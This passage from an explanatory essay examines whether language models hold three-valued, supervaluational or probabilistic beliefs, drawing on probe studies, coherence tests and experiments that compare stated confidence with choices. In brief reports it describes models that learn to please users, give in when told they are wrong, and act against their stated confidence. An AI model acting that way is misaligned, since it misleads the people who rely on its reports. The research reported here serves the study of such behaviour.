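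No probe in any layer did better than chance while ignoring the premises, so there was no sign that the model separately records what it would believe without the text. Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activity for premises in the larger Llama 2 model away from "true". Scores fell for hypotheses the premises supported, by about ten percentage points at most, and rose for hypotheses they contradicted. This goes some way towards meeting the use condition, since one truth-like reading influences another. It doesn't show an effect on the model's answers, because the researchers measured the change with the same direction they had used to shift the premises.

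*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why irrelevant surrounding text might affect a probe's score. True sentences tend to cluster together in ordinary writing, as do false ones, so a model can predict text better by tracking how reliable the passage has been so far. Consistent with this, pretrained models gave the correct completion a lower probability after two false sentences than after true ones, and shifting the models' internal activity along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. A probe's score for "in locker 1" could therefore reflect how trustworthy the parcel text looks, as well as what it implies about the locker.

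### Larger models and longer conversations

Context also matters in a model about twice the size of the larger Llama 2. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, comparing its activity for "Yes" and "No" as answers to the same question. Their first probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers at first. Then a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model should answer every question wrongly. After a few such exchanges, the probe classified the wrong answers as factual. It had presumably learned to detect the expected answer, which in normal conversation is usually the true one.

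The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the new probe would respond to facts whatever answer the user wanted. In a conversation about the model's own consciousness, the probe's readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) reversed. The same happened when the researchers replayed a conversation that a different model had produced. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

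Whether a language model has experiences is contested, which might explain why the probe's reading changed so easily. To check this, Lampinen and colleagues added a conversation in which the model makes extravagant claims about chakras and eventually calls itself a god, where the right answers are less open to dispute. Those readings also reversed, so a reversal doesn't show that the model had marked the statement as open. The result fits the idea that the model takes on a role and the probe tracks what is true for that role, which would make it hard to infer the model's own belief about the parcel from a single score.

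*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares relevant and random context. Adding context generally increased the separation between true and false statements, and in most cases relevant context changed the truth directions more than random context did. This is more encouraging than the gibberish result, but the comparison covers only the final layer. Neither of these newer studies repeats the test that matters most for the parcel, in which the premises are relevant but leave the hypothesis open.

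### What survives rewording

In *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes meet the requirement that rewording a statement not change the result. They added typos to statements and rephrased them without changing their meaning, using four model families, five datasets and three probing methods. True and false statements became harder to tell apart as the wording grew less like the text that models see in pre-training, so the separation held mainly for statements in familiar wording.

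This makes the familiarity problem worse, since odd phrasing can weaken the signal for a plain fact, just as an invented name might. If a probe gave a middling score to "Locker the first is where one finds the parcel", we could not tell whether the model represented the location as left open by the text or the phrasing alone had produced the score. A fair test would use several ordinary wordings of each parcel statement and compare them with equally ordinary statements that the text settles, such as "The parcel is in a locker".

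## Compound questions on which the three readings give different answers

When a user asks only whether the parcel is in locker 1, "I can't tell" is a reasonable answer on all three readings. The readings give different answers to compound questions, as the table shows. The credences in the table are calculated from weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. On the three-valued reading, "in 1", "in 2" and "in 3" are each undetermined.

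| Statement about the parcel | Three-valued | Supervaluational | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| in 1 | undetermined | undetermined | 0.7 |
| in 1 or not in 1 | undetermined | supertrue | 1 |
| in 1 and in 2 | undetermined | superfalse | 0 |
| in 1, 2 or 3 | undetermined | supertrue | 1 |
| in 2 if not in 1 | undetermined | undetermined | 2/3 or 0.9 |

The last row has two numbers because "if" has more than one meaning. Logic textbooks often treat "B if A" as "not A, or B". "In 2 if not in 1" then means the same as "in 1 or in 2", which has a credence of 0.9. But someone who asks how likely the parcel is to be in locker 2 if it isn't in locker 1 usually wants the credence given that locker 1 is empty, which is 2/3. "In 2 or 3 if not in 1" has a credence of 1 on both meanings. It is supertrue, but undetermined on Kleene's tables.

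### The order of the readings

Suppose that every simple statement marked true is true in all completions, and every one marked false is false in all of them. Then any compound that Kleene's tables make true is supertrue, and any that they make false is superfalse. The proof takes the connectives one at a time:

- "Not A" is true by the tables only if A is false. A is then false in every completion, so "not A" is true in every completion. The same holds with true and false exchanged.
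- "A and B" is true by the tables only if both parts are. Both are then true in every completion, and so is the whole. It is false only if some part is false, and that part makes the whole false in every completion.
- "A or B" works like "and" with true and false exchanged.

Every compound is built by repeating these steps, so the result holds for all of them. A supertrue statement has probability 1 because the weights of all the completions add up to 1.

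The first implication does not reverse, because "in 1 or not in 1" is supertrue but undetermined by the tables. The second reverses if every completion has a positive weight, since any completion that made the statement false would then lower its probability below 1. The reverse fails if some completion has a weight of zero. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for lockers 1, 2 and 3 give "in 1 or in 2" a probability of 1, although the text allows locker 3. Zero weights are sometimes unavoidable. If the parcel could weigh anything from 8 to 10 kilograms, with all values equally likely, then each exact value has a weight of zero, so "it does not weigh exactly 9 kilograms" has probability 1 without being supertrue.

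For the same text, the three readings differ on which statements are settled and on whether some open statements are more credible than others, but no statement is true on one reading and false on another. A researcher who makes a model choose between "true" and "false" therefore misses most of the differences between the readings.

### A test for a model

Suppose the parcel text also says that the sender lives in Oslo. A researcher can ask the questions below and accept "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" as answers. The last column shows the answers of a model that picks one completion without saying so and answers from it.

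| Question | Three-valued | Supervaluational or probabilistic | One completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the parcel in locker 1 or locker 2? | cannot tell | cannot tell | yes or no |
| Is at least one of the three lockers occupied? | cannot tell | yes | yes |
| Is the parcel in both locker 1 and locker 2? | cannot tell | no | no |
| If locker 1 is empty, is the parcel in 2 or 3? | cannot tell | yes | yes |
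| Is the parcel in locker 1, or does the sender live in Oslo? | yes | yes | yes |

The contrast between the top two rows matters most. Both questions amount to "or" statements whose parts are all open, so a model that uses Kleene's tables should treat them alike. The Oslo question is a control. A model that answers "cannot tell" there too may handle long questions badly or abstain too readily, so its other abstentions are poor evidence that it uses the tables. "In 1 or not in 1" is less useful because a model may have learned the pattern from logic textbooks and answer without using anything it has recorded about the parcel.

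The text can separate the supervaluational reading from the probabilistic one only if it makes some lockers more likely than others. For example, it could state that the clerk puts 70% of parcels in locker 1, 20% in locker 2 and 10% in locker 3. A model with matching credences should send the user to locker 1 first, assign 90% to "in 1 or in 2", and assign about 67% to locker 2 if locker 1 is empty. Almost any chatbot will give a percentage when asked, so the evidence is whether the percentages are consistent with each other.

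Each question needs its own conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them. The order of questions also substantially changed the probabilities that two models reported after receiving evidence in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026). The researcher should also renumber the lockers between trials, so that a habit of favouring locker 1 averages out.

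Finally, the researcher should ask every question in several wordings, to tell an unstable answer from an inconsistent state. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives a way to do this. Suppose a model's percentages for the three lockers add up to 112, 97 and 103 in three wordings. The average excess over 100 is 4 points, and its square is 16. The three excesses have a variance of 57, so rewording alone would give their average a variance of about 57/3 = 19. Since 16 is less than 19, rewording can account for the whole average excess. If the sums are instead 112, 109 and 115, the average excess is 12 and the variance is only 9. Subtracting 9/3 from 144 leaves 141, whose square root is a persistent excess of about 11.9 points. One set of lockers gives only a rough estimate, so Potash averages over many questions before taking the root. For answers in words, the researcher can compare how often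 rewording changes the answer to the test questions and to the control.

No published study that runs this whole test on open statements has come to light. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, come closest. They asked three models for the probabilities of future events, such as a Spider-Man film scoring 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and checked three rules:

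- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- The probabilities of exclusive events that cover every case should add up to 1.
- An event should not be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so a score of at least 95% can't be likelier than a score of at least 90%.

When each question had its own conversation, answers broke the rules in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation common to different conversations. That is plausible for film scores, but the lack of one may matter less for the parcel, because the text comes with every question. Filbry and colleagues also asked only for numbers, so their results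 can show whether answers fit the probabilistic reading but not whether another reading fits better.

A related test, in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), checks whether a model's updated probabilities follow from its other probabilities. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, it multiplies the model's initial probability for each of four hypotheses by the probability the model gives the evidence under that hypothesis, and measures how far the model's updated probabilities are from the result. Suppose a model starts with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three lockers, and the clerk says "I think I used locker 1". If the model gives that remark a probability of 0.8 when the parcel is in locker 1 and 0.1 otherwise, the products are 0.56, 0.02 and 0.01. Its updated probability for locker 1 should then be 0.56 divided by their sum, 0.59, or about 0.95.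 As the paper's title indicates, models do not consistently update this way.

### Averaging over an unstated fact

Suppose a model's credence that the parcel is dry is 0.5 if it is in locker 1, 0.9 if it is in locker 2 and 1 if it is in locker 3. By the law of total probability, its overall credence should be

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.63.

Potash tested whether the answers of seven recent models follow this law. In one family of questions, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to infer which from a record of past reports. In separate calls, Potash asked the models how likely the plant is to close, how likely one source is to be careful, how likely the plant is to close if that source is careful, and how likely it is to close if the source is careless. Other families were about machine faults and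 claims made up of several linked parts. Some versions stated every probability, while others used only words such as "usually".

The residual is the difference in log-odds between the direct answer and the answer calculated from the parts, where the log-odds of *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If a model directly gave "dry" a probability of 0.7 and the calculated probability was 0.63, the residual would be about 0.32. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

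| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent part (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
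| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

The persistent part is calculated from squared residuals, so a few large residuals can raise it above the residuals' average size. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, was almost exact on most questions and far off on a few.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average residual, but averaging across wordings removes most of GLM's inconsistency and leaves much of Gemini's. The intervals are wide because this part of the study used only 57 items. GPT-6.1 Sol has a detectable persistent inconsistency and Claude Opus 5.5 does not. However, GPT's answers were less noisy, which made a small inconsistency easier to detect, so this difference doesn't show that Opus is more coherent.

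All seven models passed easier checks, such as whether the probabilities of a source being careful and careless add up to 1, and did well when the records stated every number and the calculation was short. Results were worst for claims with several linked parts and only verbal information, where the average residual was 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini. Among three wordings of the same question, the one that drew more reasoning did not produce more consistent answers.

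Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors against the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, because two answers that differ a lot can't both be close to the truth. The residual can still flag an unreliable answer when the true probability is unknown, but it doesn't show which answer to drop. Among Gemini's most inconsistent answers, the calculated probability was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku.

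The verbal questions provide the best evidence for the probabilistic reading. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had to supply their own numbers on these questions without seeing their other answers, and their average residuals were still between 0.04 and 0.23, depending on the family. A lasting set of credences would explain this. But both models wrote a few hundred tokens of reasoning before each answer, so they may have done a similar calculation from the same records every time. Potash also required a single probability in every reply, so a model could not show that it regarded the matter as merely undetermined.

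### Noisy reports of a coherent state

A defender of the probabilistic reading can reply that a model's credences are coherent and only its reports are noisy. Zhu and Griffiths give a version of this reply in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). They found that earlier models' judgements broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. When they repeated a question, the answers varied most for events with intermediate probabilities and least for those near 0 or 1. Sampling would produce this pattern, because if each of *n* random draws succeeds with probability *p*, the share of successes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is largest at *p* = 0.5.

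Zhu and Griffiths explain the errors by comparison with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement. On that model, people imagine *n* cases, count those in which the event happens, and pull the resulting share towards the middle because the sample is small. The average report is

(*np* + *b*)/(*n* + 2*b*),

where *b* sets the strength of the pull. With *n* = 8 and *b* = 1, credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to average reports of 0.66, 0.26 and 0.18. These add up to 1.10, although the credences behind them are coherent. Averaging more answers would not remove the excess. A researcher who compared only "in 1" with "not in 1" would miss it, because those reports are 0.66 and 0.34.

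So an inconsistency that survives rewording does not refute the reply, but it limits the forms the reply can take. Plain noise could account for most of GLM 5.3's residuals. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku, a defender needs some systematic distortion, such as the pull towards the middle. That distortion could produce a different residual for each item, as Potash found, but then one choice of *n* and *b* for each model should predict the residuals on new items. Without such a check, the reply is too flexible. At *n* = 0, for example, every report is 50% whatever the model's credences are.

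Defenders of the other readings can give the same reply. A model that believes whatever is supertrue might also sometimes answer "cannot tell" about "in 1, 2 or 3" because of noise. This is another reason to compare its answers here with its answers to the Oslo question.

### Probes on "and" and "or"

A model's answers to compound questions depend on how it uses language as well as on what it has recorded. Researchers can avoid some of the effect of language use by probing the model's internal activity. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the same facts joined by "and" or "or". The probes did better than chance on both kinds of compound, and on three of the six topics they did clearly better with "and" than with "or".

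Bao and colleagues suggest that a probe can do well on this test only if the model combines the truth values of the parts. The test is too easy to support that, because it only measures whether true compounds tend to score higher than false ones with the same connective. A probe that averaged the truth values of the two parts, regardless of the connective, would get a perfect score for both "and" and "or". True "and" compounds have two true parts and so the highest average, while false "or" compounds have two false parts and so the lowest. A better test would compare "Riga is in Latvia and Oslo is in Sweden" with "Riga is in Latvia or Oslo is in Sweden", which have the same parts but opposite truth values.

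Even a perfect result on these statements would not favour any of the three readings, because every part of each statement was true or false, and in that case all three readings agree with ordinary logic. Telling the readings apart requires a probe's scores for "in 1 or in 2" and "in 1, 2 or 3" after the parcel text.

### Three values with probabilities

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, combine two of the readings. They applied the three-class probe to 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and converted its scores into probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither. They then did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P", using a three-valued rule for "given" that W. S. Cooper and John Cantwell developed:

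| | P is true | P is neither | P is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is true | true | neither | false |
| x is neither | true | neither | false |
| x is false | neither | neither | neither |

If x is true, or neither true nor false, the conditional has the same value as P. If x is false, the conditional is neither true nor false. Dies and colleagues chose this rule so that a statement can serve as a condition even when the model suspends judgement on it.

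"Given that the parcel is not in 1, it is in 2" is true in the completion where the parcel is in locker 2, false in the one where it is in locker 3, and neither true nor false in the one where it is in locker 1. Cantwell defines a statement's probability as its probability of being true divided by its probability of being true or false. Here that is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3, the usual credence in "in 2" given "not in 1".

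The rule lacks an advantage of Kleene's tables, under which a settled value stays settled when new information arrives. "Given that the parcel is in locker 1, the sender lives in Oslo" is true while the location is open, but becomes neither true nor false once the user reports that locker 1 is empty. "Neither" is therefore ambiguous for a conditional, since it can mark something unknown, as it does for a simple statement, or a condition that failed.

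A set of probabilities for x, P and "Given x, P" is coherent if one probability distribution over the nine combinations of values could produce all three. Dies and colleagues prove that the probabilities are coherent exactly when they satisfy four constraints. The last column shows whether each constraint holds for the parcel, where x is "not in 1" and P is "in 2".

| Constraint | Reason | Parcel |
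|---|---|---|
| true(given x, P) ≤ true(P) | The conditional is true only if P is true. | 0.2 ≤ 0.2 |
| false(given x, P) ≤ false(P) | The conditional is false only if P is false. | 0.1 ≤ 0.8 |
| false(x) ≤ neither(given x, P) | If x is false, the conditional is neither. | 0.7 ≤ 0.7 |
| neither(given x, P) ≤ neither(P) + false(x) | The conditional is neither only if P is neither or x is false. | 0.7 ≤ 0 + 0.7 |

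For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs met all four constraints. This is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers paired statements that the probe had classified as true with ones it had not classified as false, so false(P), neither(P) and false(x) were often close to zero. Misplacing a few percentage points of probability is then enough to break the constraints on false(given x, P) and neither(given x, P), the two that failed most often.

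They therefore also measured how far each set of nine probabilities was from the nearest coherent set, as the root-mean-square change per probability. The median across models was 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words.

The probabilities are close to coherent, but that is weak evidence about what kind of state the models are in. The researchers trained the probe for conditionals on labels from the Cooper-Cantwell table, so the training itself produces some agreement with the table. Large distances from coherence are also less likely when probabilities are near 0 and 1. A fairer baseline would be the distance measured after randomly swapping the conditionals' probabilities between pairs.

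Near-coherence also fits more than one reading. A model with ordinary credences, which gives no probability to "neither" for simple statements, can meet all four constraints exactly. So can a model that is certain of one of the three values for each statement and combines them by the table. On the supervaluational reading, linked statements cause a violation. "Not in 1" and "in 2 or 3" are both undetermined, but supposing "not in 1" leaves only completions in which "in 2 or 3" is true. A probe that measured these states accurately would give true(given x, P) a value of 1 and true(P) a value of 0. Pairs like this could distinguish the readings, but most of the study's pairs join unrelated facts, and its "neither" statements again contain invented names.

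The constraints also cover only one pair at a time. Credences of 0.5 in each of the three lockers satisfy them, since any two of these credences could be correct together, but all three add up to 1.5.

The study's main measure is stability, and coherence was only a check on it. A belief's stability is calculated by taking as conditions the other statements that the model does not reject, and finding the share that leave the belief's probability above a threshold. Dies and colleagues use the raw probability that the conditional is true, which for the parcel is 0.2 rather than 2/3. They chose this so that a shift from "true" to "neither" counts against a belief. The drawback is that, if the probabilities are coherent, a condition can never raise the support for a belief.

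They then matched beliefs with nearly equal probabilities and challenged the model three times with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. This is some evidence that a single number per statement leaves out part of a model's state. But most of the conditions were irrelevant to the belief, and a credence that Surat is in India should not change when somebody mentions an unrelated city. Low stability may partly reflect how easily irrelevant text disturbs the probe, as gibberish did in Schouten and colleagues' experiments.

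### Whether models ought to be coherent

An incoherent model has made a mistake only if coherence is a standard that applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this standard does not apply to a model that has only been pre-trained. Humans learn from a world without contradictions, but such a model learns from text full of them, and its task is to reproduce the patterns in that text. If half the writers say the parcel is in locker 1 and half say it is not, the model does its task well by predicting both statements.

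Once training rewards truthfulness, they argue, the standard does apply, and for degrees of belief they rely on a theorem by James Joyce. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a better Brier score wherever the truth lies. Take the incoherent credences from the ticket example, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and lower each by a fifteenth to make them coherent. Adding up the squared errors gives:

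| Where the parcel is | Score for 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 | Score after lowering each |
|---|---|---|
| locker 1 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| locker 2 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| locker 3 | 1.460 | 1.447 |

Lower scores are better, so a model that aims at accuracy has a reason to prefer the coherent credences even without knowing where the parcel is. This argument assumes that the model aims at truth, but chatbots also learn to please users, and they keep much of what they learned from contradictory text. An incoherent answer could therefore be irrational, or it could be a successful imitation of that text. To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose contradictions researchers control. They report from such work that a model's probabilities largely track how incoherent its training text was, and that its updating falls far short of Bayes' rule.

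They also doubt that rules for updating beliefs apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. That seems too strict for a single conversation. When the user writes that locker 1 is empty, that remark serves as evidence for all the model's later statements about the parcel.

Coherence can also improve where no such standard applies. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger pre-trained models update more consistently with Bayes' rule, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. This may be because a coherent picture of the world helps a model predict text. Coherence is therefore worth measuring when attributing beliefs, whether or not a model deserves criticism for lacking it.

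A standard of consistency would not count against Kleene's tables. A model that can't tell whether the parcel is in any of lockers 1, 2 and 3 has missed a conclusion, but it hasn't contradicted itself. This is a fault only under the stronger standard that a model should believe everything that follows from the text, which no person or machine could meet for every sentence.

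## Whether a single degree of belief predicts what models say and choose

Potash compared models' stated probabilities only with each other. If a model has a credence, its choices should reflect that credence too. A model with a credence of 0.2 that the parcel is in locker 2 should refuse an even bet on it, but accept a bet that pays nine to one. Smolin and Wilder tested this by asking many different questions about the same fact.

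### Sixteen questions about one fact

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a short patient profile, and the unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact is whether a particular player is one. In the third, the model reads about two conditions of a social science experiment and judges whether the first produced the higher average outcome.

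Each model answered 16 questions about every case and wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Three questions asked how likely the fact was: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions at four levels of risk, each in three framings. For locker 2, with a credence of 0.2, they would look like this:

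| Open locker 2 if its probability is at least | Cost of missing the parcel, if opening the wrong locker costs 1 | Bet: points won if it is in locker 2 (otherwise lose 1) | Right choice at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 | no |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | either |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | yes |
| 5% | 19 | 19 | yes |

The same choice is best under all three framings in each row. A bet that wins *r* points has an expected gain of 0.2*r* − 0.8, which is −0.4 for *r* = 2 and 1 for *r* = 9. The bet breaks even at a credence of 1/(*r* + 1).

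Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β > 0.

For a given question, α and β are the same in every case, so nobody can adjust them to fit a single patient. Because β is positive, a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" where the log-odds of *z* equal −α/β, which is its decision threshold. A larger β makes the threshold sharper. With a threshold of 1/3 and β = 3, a model says "yes" 99% of the time at *z* = 0.7 and 11% of the time at *z* = 0.2. With β = 0.5, the figures are 68% and 41%. Stated probabilities scatter around *z* itself, which gives the hidden number its scale. Without these restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour.

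Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on about four fifths of the cases. For the rest, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. For the strongest of the nine models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance is 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, and predictability broadly rose with general capability. For the strongest models, the predictions stayed accurate for framings and domains left out of the fit.

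For the best models, a single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. It captured over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. If the full set of answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly, for example, the stated probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

Weak models also responded differently to equivalent framings. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the same risk in another framing. Such a model might open locker 2 when told to do so at 10% or above, but decline the nine-to-one bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities, though they note that reluctance to bet could also be risk aversion. The framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

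### What one number rules out

This is good evidence that the behaviour of strong models depends on something graded. On the three-valued reading, and on the supervaluational reading without weights, "this patient has kidney disease" is undetermined whether the patient's probability of having it is 5% or 30%. We therefore can't use that label to predict which of the two patients a model will screen when the threshold is 10%. A defender of either reading could add a separate ranking of the open possibilities, but the ranking would then function as a credence.

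The result is much weaker evidence that the graded quantity obeys the rules of probability. Each case concerned only one statement, so a model could pass by acting consistently on values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three lockers, even though these add up to 1.2.

Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers per case. The second could push any decision in either direction, but adding it hardly changed the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. This result does not rule out the intervals that sets of probability functions produce, because the second number did not represent the end of an interval and the questions could not reveal one very well. In Elga's example, the sign of an interval is that someone turns down both a bet on an event and a bet against it, but Smolin and Wilder offered only bets on the event.

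A single number can also predict choices well when the underlying belief is an interval. If every interval were 0.2 wide, its lower end would always be 0.1 below its midpoint, so the midpoint would predict even very cautious choices. A second number improves the prediction only if the width varies between cases with similar midpoints. The two-number version could have detected some such variation, for example if wide intervals made bets less attractive than the stated probability suggested. The result is therefore some evidence against intervals of varying width, but not against intervals in general.

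The choice of facts limits the result further. Every case had a real yes-or-no answer, and the profiles and transcripts usually contained evidence about it. None of the questions allowed "cannot tell"; the closest option was "neither likely nor unlikely". A single degree of belief may predict a model's behaviour well when there is evidence to weigh, yet fail for texts like the parcel one, which contains no evidence about which locker it is.

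The experiment also doesn't show that a model stores the number. The model reasons before every answer, so it could estimate the risk afresh from the same profile all 16 times. An interpretationist can still count this as belief, because the attribution predicts behaviour. The representational account requires evidence from inside the model, and some of that evidence suggests more than one number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence. The stated confidence was too high while the internal signal was accurate. This difference matters because signals in perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together. A purely behavioural test would miss the internal signal if none of the answers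 depended on it.

### The model or the run

A chatbot that answers the parcel question twice may reason differently each time and reach different probabilities. To measure this variation, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per domain without asking for a number. They sampled five reasoning passages per case, then five separate probability answers after each passage, for a total of 750 answers per model in each domain.

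About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between the reasoning passages. Suppose the answers after one passage about locker 1 cluster around 0.6 and those after another cluster around 0.8. The distance between the clusters counts toward that half, and the scatter within each cluster counts toward the rest. This share does not show how large the variation is. If all 25 answers fell between 0.69 and 0.71, the differences between passages would hardly matter, even if they accounted for half of the variation.

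In a second experiment, they asked all 16 questions after each of 20 passages per case. Answers given after one passage predicted, with some success, the answers given after another, so runs of the same model tend to share beliefs. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same passage.

So it makes sense to attribute beliefs to both the trained model and a particular run, but the beliefs are different. The trained model tends to reach certain credences, and a particular run reaches one of them. If a model's runs average 0.7 for locker 1 but one run has reasoned its way to 0.95, a user who asks whether that run's "Yes" was honest needs to know the 0.95. A developer who wants to know how the model will treat the next thousand users needs the average and the spread across runs.

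A model's preferred choice can change even within a single run. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested the open model gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

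In the 753 decisions where the written reasoning also announced a choice, the forced choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. These forced choices show preferences between actions, not credences, and changes in the model's reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred move. Still, anyone who attributes a belief to a run should say when in the run the model held it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that several leading models became more overconfident about succeeding as they worked through multi-step tasks.

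### Stated confidence that does not match choices

Other studies have found much less agreement between stated confidence and action. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probability of future events. They then showed the models the odds on a prediction market and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side.

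All the models except Gemma could bet correctly in a simple case, choosing the right side when given a fair coin and market odds of 25% or 75%. The case is simple because neither outcome is more likely than the other. But if a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 75%, the model should bet against the event, even though its own estimate is above 50%. A model that always bets on the more likely outcome would get this wrong and still pass the coin test. This habit could explain some of the mismatches without any hidden change of belief. The market odds are also new evidence, and a model that fully adopted them would have no reason to prefer either side.

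Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments without odds. In one, models could search for an answer if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. Models generally searched more, and gave in to the user more often, when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and almost absent for some models. Across all the experiments, better calibration was only weakly correlated with better consistency, at 0.17 on average.

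In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that does not require knowing a model's preferences. If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about a fact, the model's choice should give no further information about that fact. Suppose a model states a 50% probability of locker 1 for each of many parcels. If it opens locker 1 more often when the parcel is there than when it isn't, it is using information that the 50% leaves out.

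They applied the test to four medical tasks with four set-ups: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations, choices contained some information about the diagnosis beyond the stated probability, though mostly not much. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three. Choices also moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, clearly in nine combinations and less clearly in six; one violated the pattern. Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily do well on the law of total probability, so acting on stated probabilities and stating coherent ones seem to be separate abilities.

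Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check and found very little information left over in capable models, under 5% in relative terms. However, they estimated the hidden number from all 16 answers, including the decision they were checking. The estimate therefore already reflected that decision, which left less for the decision to add and made this check easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues' test of one stated probability.

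Models fail most clearly when deciding whether to answer at all. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty λ for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, answering has a positive expected score only if confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. Models still answered almost every question. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but it made the choice its stated confidence implied in only 26% of cases. Applying the rule to its stated confidence would have raised its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09.

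These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. Wang and colleagues tested mostly smaller or faster models, at thresholds of up to 99%, while Smolin and Wilder's thresholds stopped at 33%. Training that rewards answering could also interfere with a decision not to answer, but not with a decision to screen a patient, so a model might act on its credence about a patient's kidneys but not on its credence about its own answers.

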